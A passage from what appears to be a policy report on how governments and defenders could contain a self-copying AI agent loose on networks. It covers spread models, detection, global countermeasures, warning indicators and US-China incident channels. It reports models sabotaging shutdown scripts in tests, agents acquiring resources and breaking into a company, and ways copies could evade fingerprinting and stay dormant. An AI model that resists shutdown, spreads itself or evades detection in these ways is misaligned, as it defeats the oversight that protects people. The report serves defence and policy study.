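If b is 0.7, a copy makes another about every 34 hours on average. With d at 0.5, a copy lasts 48 hours on average, and the number of copies doubles about every 3.5 days. With d at 0.9, a copy lasts about 27 hours, and 10,000 copies fall to one in about 46 days. What matters is whether defenders remove the average copy before it has made another. (Guan and colleagues' worm went from one copy to about 20 in a week on an undefended test network, or roughly 0.4 a day.)

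If nobody removes any copies for the first week, their number grows by a factor of about 134. At a removal rate of 0.9, that week's delay adds about 25 days to the clean-up.

Chance also matters when there are few copies. After 46 days, an average of one copy would remain, but there would be an 80 percent chance that none did. Defenders would need about 62 days to be 99 percent sure of having removed them all. Chance can also help defenders when only one copy escapes. Even with b at 0.7 and d at 0.5, that copy would die out 71 percent of the time, because defenders might find it before it had made enough others. Ten copies would all die out only about 3 percent of the time, so a government's deliberate release of many copies at once would be much harder to stop than the escape of a single agent.

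Real defenders would face several problems that this model leaves out.

Defenders may not be able to keep up with a large outbreak. Suppose they can clean 2,000 machines a day, however many are infected. With b at 0.7, they will win if they start when there are fewer than about 2,900 copies. If there are more, they will lose, because the copies will make over 2,000 new ones a day. Early warning could therefore decide the outcome even if the defence were otherwise the same.

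Dubber and Lazar expect a released agent to keep a low profile and be active only some of the time, so some copies may be hard to find. If 1 percent of 10,000 copies lie dormant and defenders find only 1 percent of the remaining dormant copies each day, about 63 will be left after 46 days, when the active ones are nearly gone. Any of them could start the outbreak again. Dubber and Lazar think removing every trace might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

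Defenders also get tired, and their employers want them back at their usual jobs. Suppose that after 30 days at a removal rate of 0.9, with 25 copies left, defenders ease off and the rate falls to 0.6. The copies will then grow back to 10,000 in another 60 days. The American military kept up its clean-up after 2008 for nearly 14 months, but it owned the infected computers.

The model also leaves out a large advantage for defenders by assuming that copies can always find new machines. Suitable hardware is limited, and owners will patch and disconnect it once they know about the danger, so the copying rate would fall as the easy hosts ran out.

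In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a criminal program that had infected more than a million computers. That April they used the servers to make infected machines delete the program, but criminals had rebuilt it by November. The police succeeded because Emotet took orders from central servers, which an AI agent running its own model on captured machines might not have.

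### Slowing the copies and finding them sooner

Most of the defences that Dubber and Lazar propose would either lower the copying rate or raise the removal rate. Dividing a network into separate segments makes it harder for an agent to move between machines. They want to find copies with machine-learning tools that learn the normal activity of, say, a power station and raise an alarm when something changes. Ordinary antivirus software looks for known programs and would miss an agent that rewrote its code. They also want telecommunications and cloud companies to look for unusual copying across many networks, since no single victim would see the whole pattern.

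Two of their ideas involve tricking the agent. Defenders could set up decoy machines to attract copies of the agent, which they could then study or trap. This seems plausible, because a decoy drew in the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website. Defenders could also feed an agent corrupted data to make it less effective. That is riskier. Dubber and Lazar say it might also make the agent erratic, and an erratic agent inside a power station could do more damage than a competent one that was only spying.

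They would also limit the number of people who ever hold such a system. They advise governments not to pass one to proxy groups, which may have neither the discipline nor the technical skill to control it. They also warn that someone with only the weights could rebuild the rest of the system. If prevention fails, paper records, manual signals and recovery plans that work offline would let people restore services without trusting the infected computers.

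Dubber and Lazar do not test any of these measures. A sensible next experiment would rerun Guan and colleagues' worm with segments, decoys and a team removing copies, and measure both rates.

### Global measures as a last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures a government might consider if ordinary removal failed and an AI system that had spread around the world posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The measures are an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and the use of specialised AI against the rogue one, each of which a state could in principle carry out quickly and alone. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and that all had severe side effects.

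A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends out a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. When the United States tested a bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. But the pulse only reaches places in direct line of sight, which from that height is about 3 percent of the Earth's surface. A state would have to set off many bombs to cover the planet, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. The pulses could also destroy the power grids that keep hospitals and water supplies running, causing much of the harm the state was trying to prevent. Shielded data centres might survive, and so would a copy of the system on an unplugged drive.

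Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but the internet has no central switch. In 2011, Egypt's government cut most of the country off from it for about five days by ordering a small number of providers to disconnect. A global shutdown would need the cooperation of thousands of network operators in rival countries, or sabotage on a vast scale. The shutdown would also stop payments, deliveries and many emergency services.

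An internet shutdown would also leave existing copies in place. In the model above, it would bring b close to zero, but it would lower d as well, because defenders use the internet to find copies and send out repairs. If d fell to 0.1, getting from 10,000 copies down to one would take about 92 days, and few countries could stand three months without the internet. If they reconnected early, the surviving copies could start spreading again. A shorter shutdown might still make sense if defenders had a repair ready and only needed time to install it.

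A specialised AI that hunted the released one would do the least damage if it worked, but it would have to break into strangers' computers and spread as fast as its target, so its makers could lose control of it too. Something similar was tried in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. A hunter that ran only on machines whose owners had agreed to it would be safer, but it would miss copies on other machines.

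### Signs to watch for

Since early action is so much cheaper, a reliable warning would be valuable. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a warning system for loss of control based on a method that intelligence agencies developed in the cold war to predict attacks. Analysts decide in advance which behaviour would be worrying (an indicator) and then look for evidence that it is happening (an indication). The seven indicators are:

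- scheming, which means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that seemed right in training but turns out to be wrong in new situations
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour after deployment

Experiments by Palisade Research indicate that telling a system to shut down, the simplest way to stop it, may not work. While a model was working on a task, a script was about to switch off its environment. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common, but some models still did it. This was a test of 2025 models, and a script is much easier to tamper with than a power switch. The results are still a good reason to put the off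 switch somewhere the agent can't reach.

The institute sorts the evidence into six levels, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has fundamentally failed and harm is occurring on a large scale). Level 1 means worrying behaviour has appeared only in research or tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. At level 4, such incidents are widespread, several indicators appear in a single case, and there is measurable harm.

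The institute published the scale before the incidents of 2026 and took no position on the current level. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to place on the scale. It happened during a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, knowingly went outside their task and broke into a real company, which sounds more like level 4. A military system might officially remain at level 1 indefinitely if the armed force treated all its secret trials as research.

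The institute admits that a system could fail in ways nobody has thought of, may already be in wide use by level 4, and may act faster than people can respond. The institute therefore favours continuous monitoring over one-off tests. Its indicators mainly cover what an AI system does by itself. They would give no warning of a spy copying the weights or a general ordering a release, and an obedient agent might spread across the world without setting off any of them except perhaps unauthorised resource acquisition. For those cases, defenders would do better to watch for large unexplained data transfers and for strangers renting many eight-chip servers.

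### Warning other governments

A released system would cross borders quickly, so governments would have to warn each other and identify what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in the game. RAND found that the participants badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to respond to other countries. During a week's delay, a government could mistakenly suspect a rival power, and the system could keep spreading. In the example above, the same delay multiplied the number of copies by 134.

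The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a closely matching Chinese statement that uses the term "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

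The channel does not seem to be working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the two countries planned to set up. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that day that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation were unclear. "Explore" sounds weaker than September's agreement to establish a channel, though it may only be a reporter's choice of words.

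The US and Chinese governments have not publicly settled what counts as an incident or who will answer a call. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count. Of these, including a stolen model would help most in the release scenario, because it would give the other side time to prepare before any copy did harm.

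In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two experts differ on how serious an incident would have to be to require a warning. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings but many more of them. Under it, OpenAI's review of its agents alone might have produced dozens of calls if the victims had been Chinese. Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since neither can pass on a warning it has not received.

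Such rules would not solve the problem for a military system, because the government would still have to admit the loss to a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. But each already knew that the other had nuclear weapons, and a warning about a missile did not reveal how to copy it.

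The government could warn data centres about an AI system without revealing anything about how it works. It could send them a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the system's weights file, which they could use to search for copies. But changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a system that altered its own file would escape the search. The government might then have to describe how the system behaves and which flaws it exploits, which is the information the government would least want to share.

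After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a separate understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi had agreed, he said, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when CNA wrote its analysis, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, just afterwards. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers the start of an operation, so an agent launched by a human would comply even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

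Fujimoto and Benz recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. An incident channel is one such measure. It is much easier to agree on than a treaty because nobody has to verify anything, but it is also easy to abandon. China and the United States have held talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that those talks stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024.
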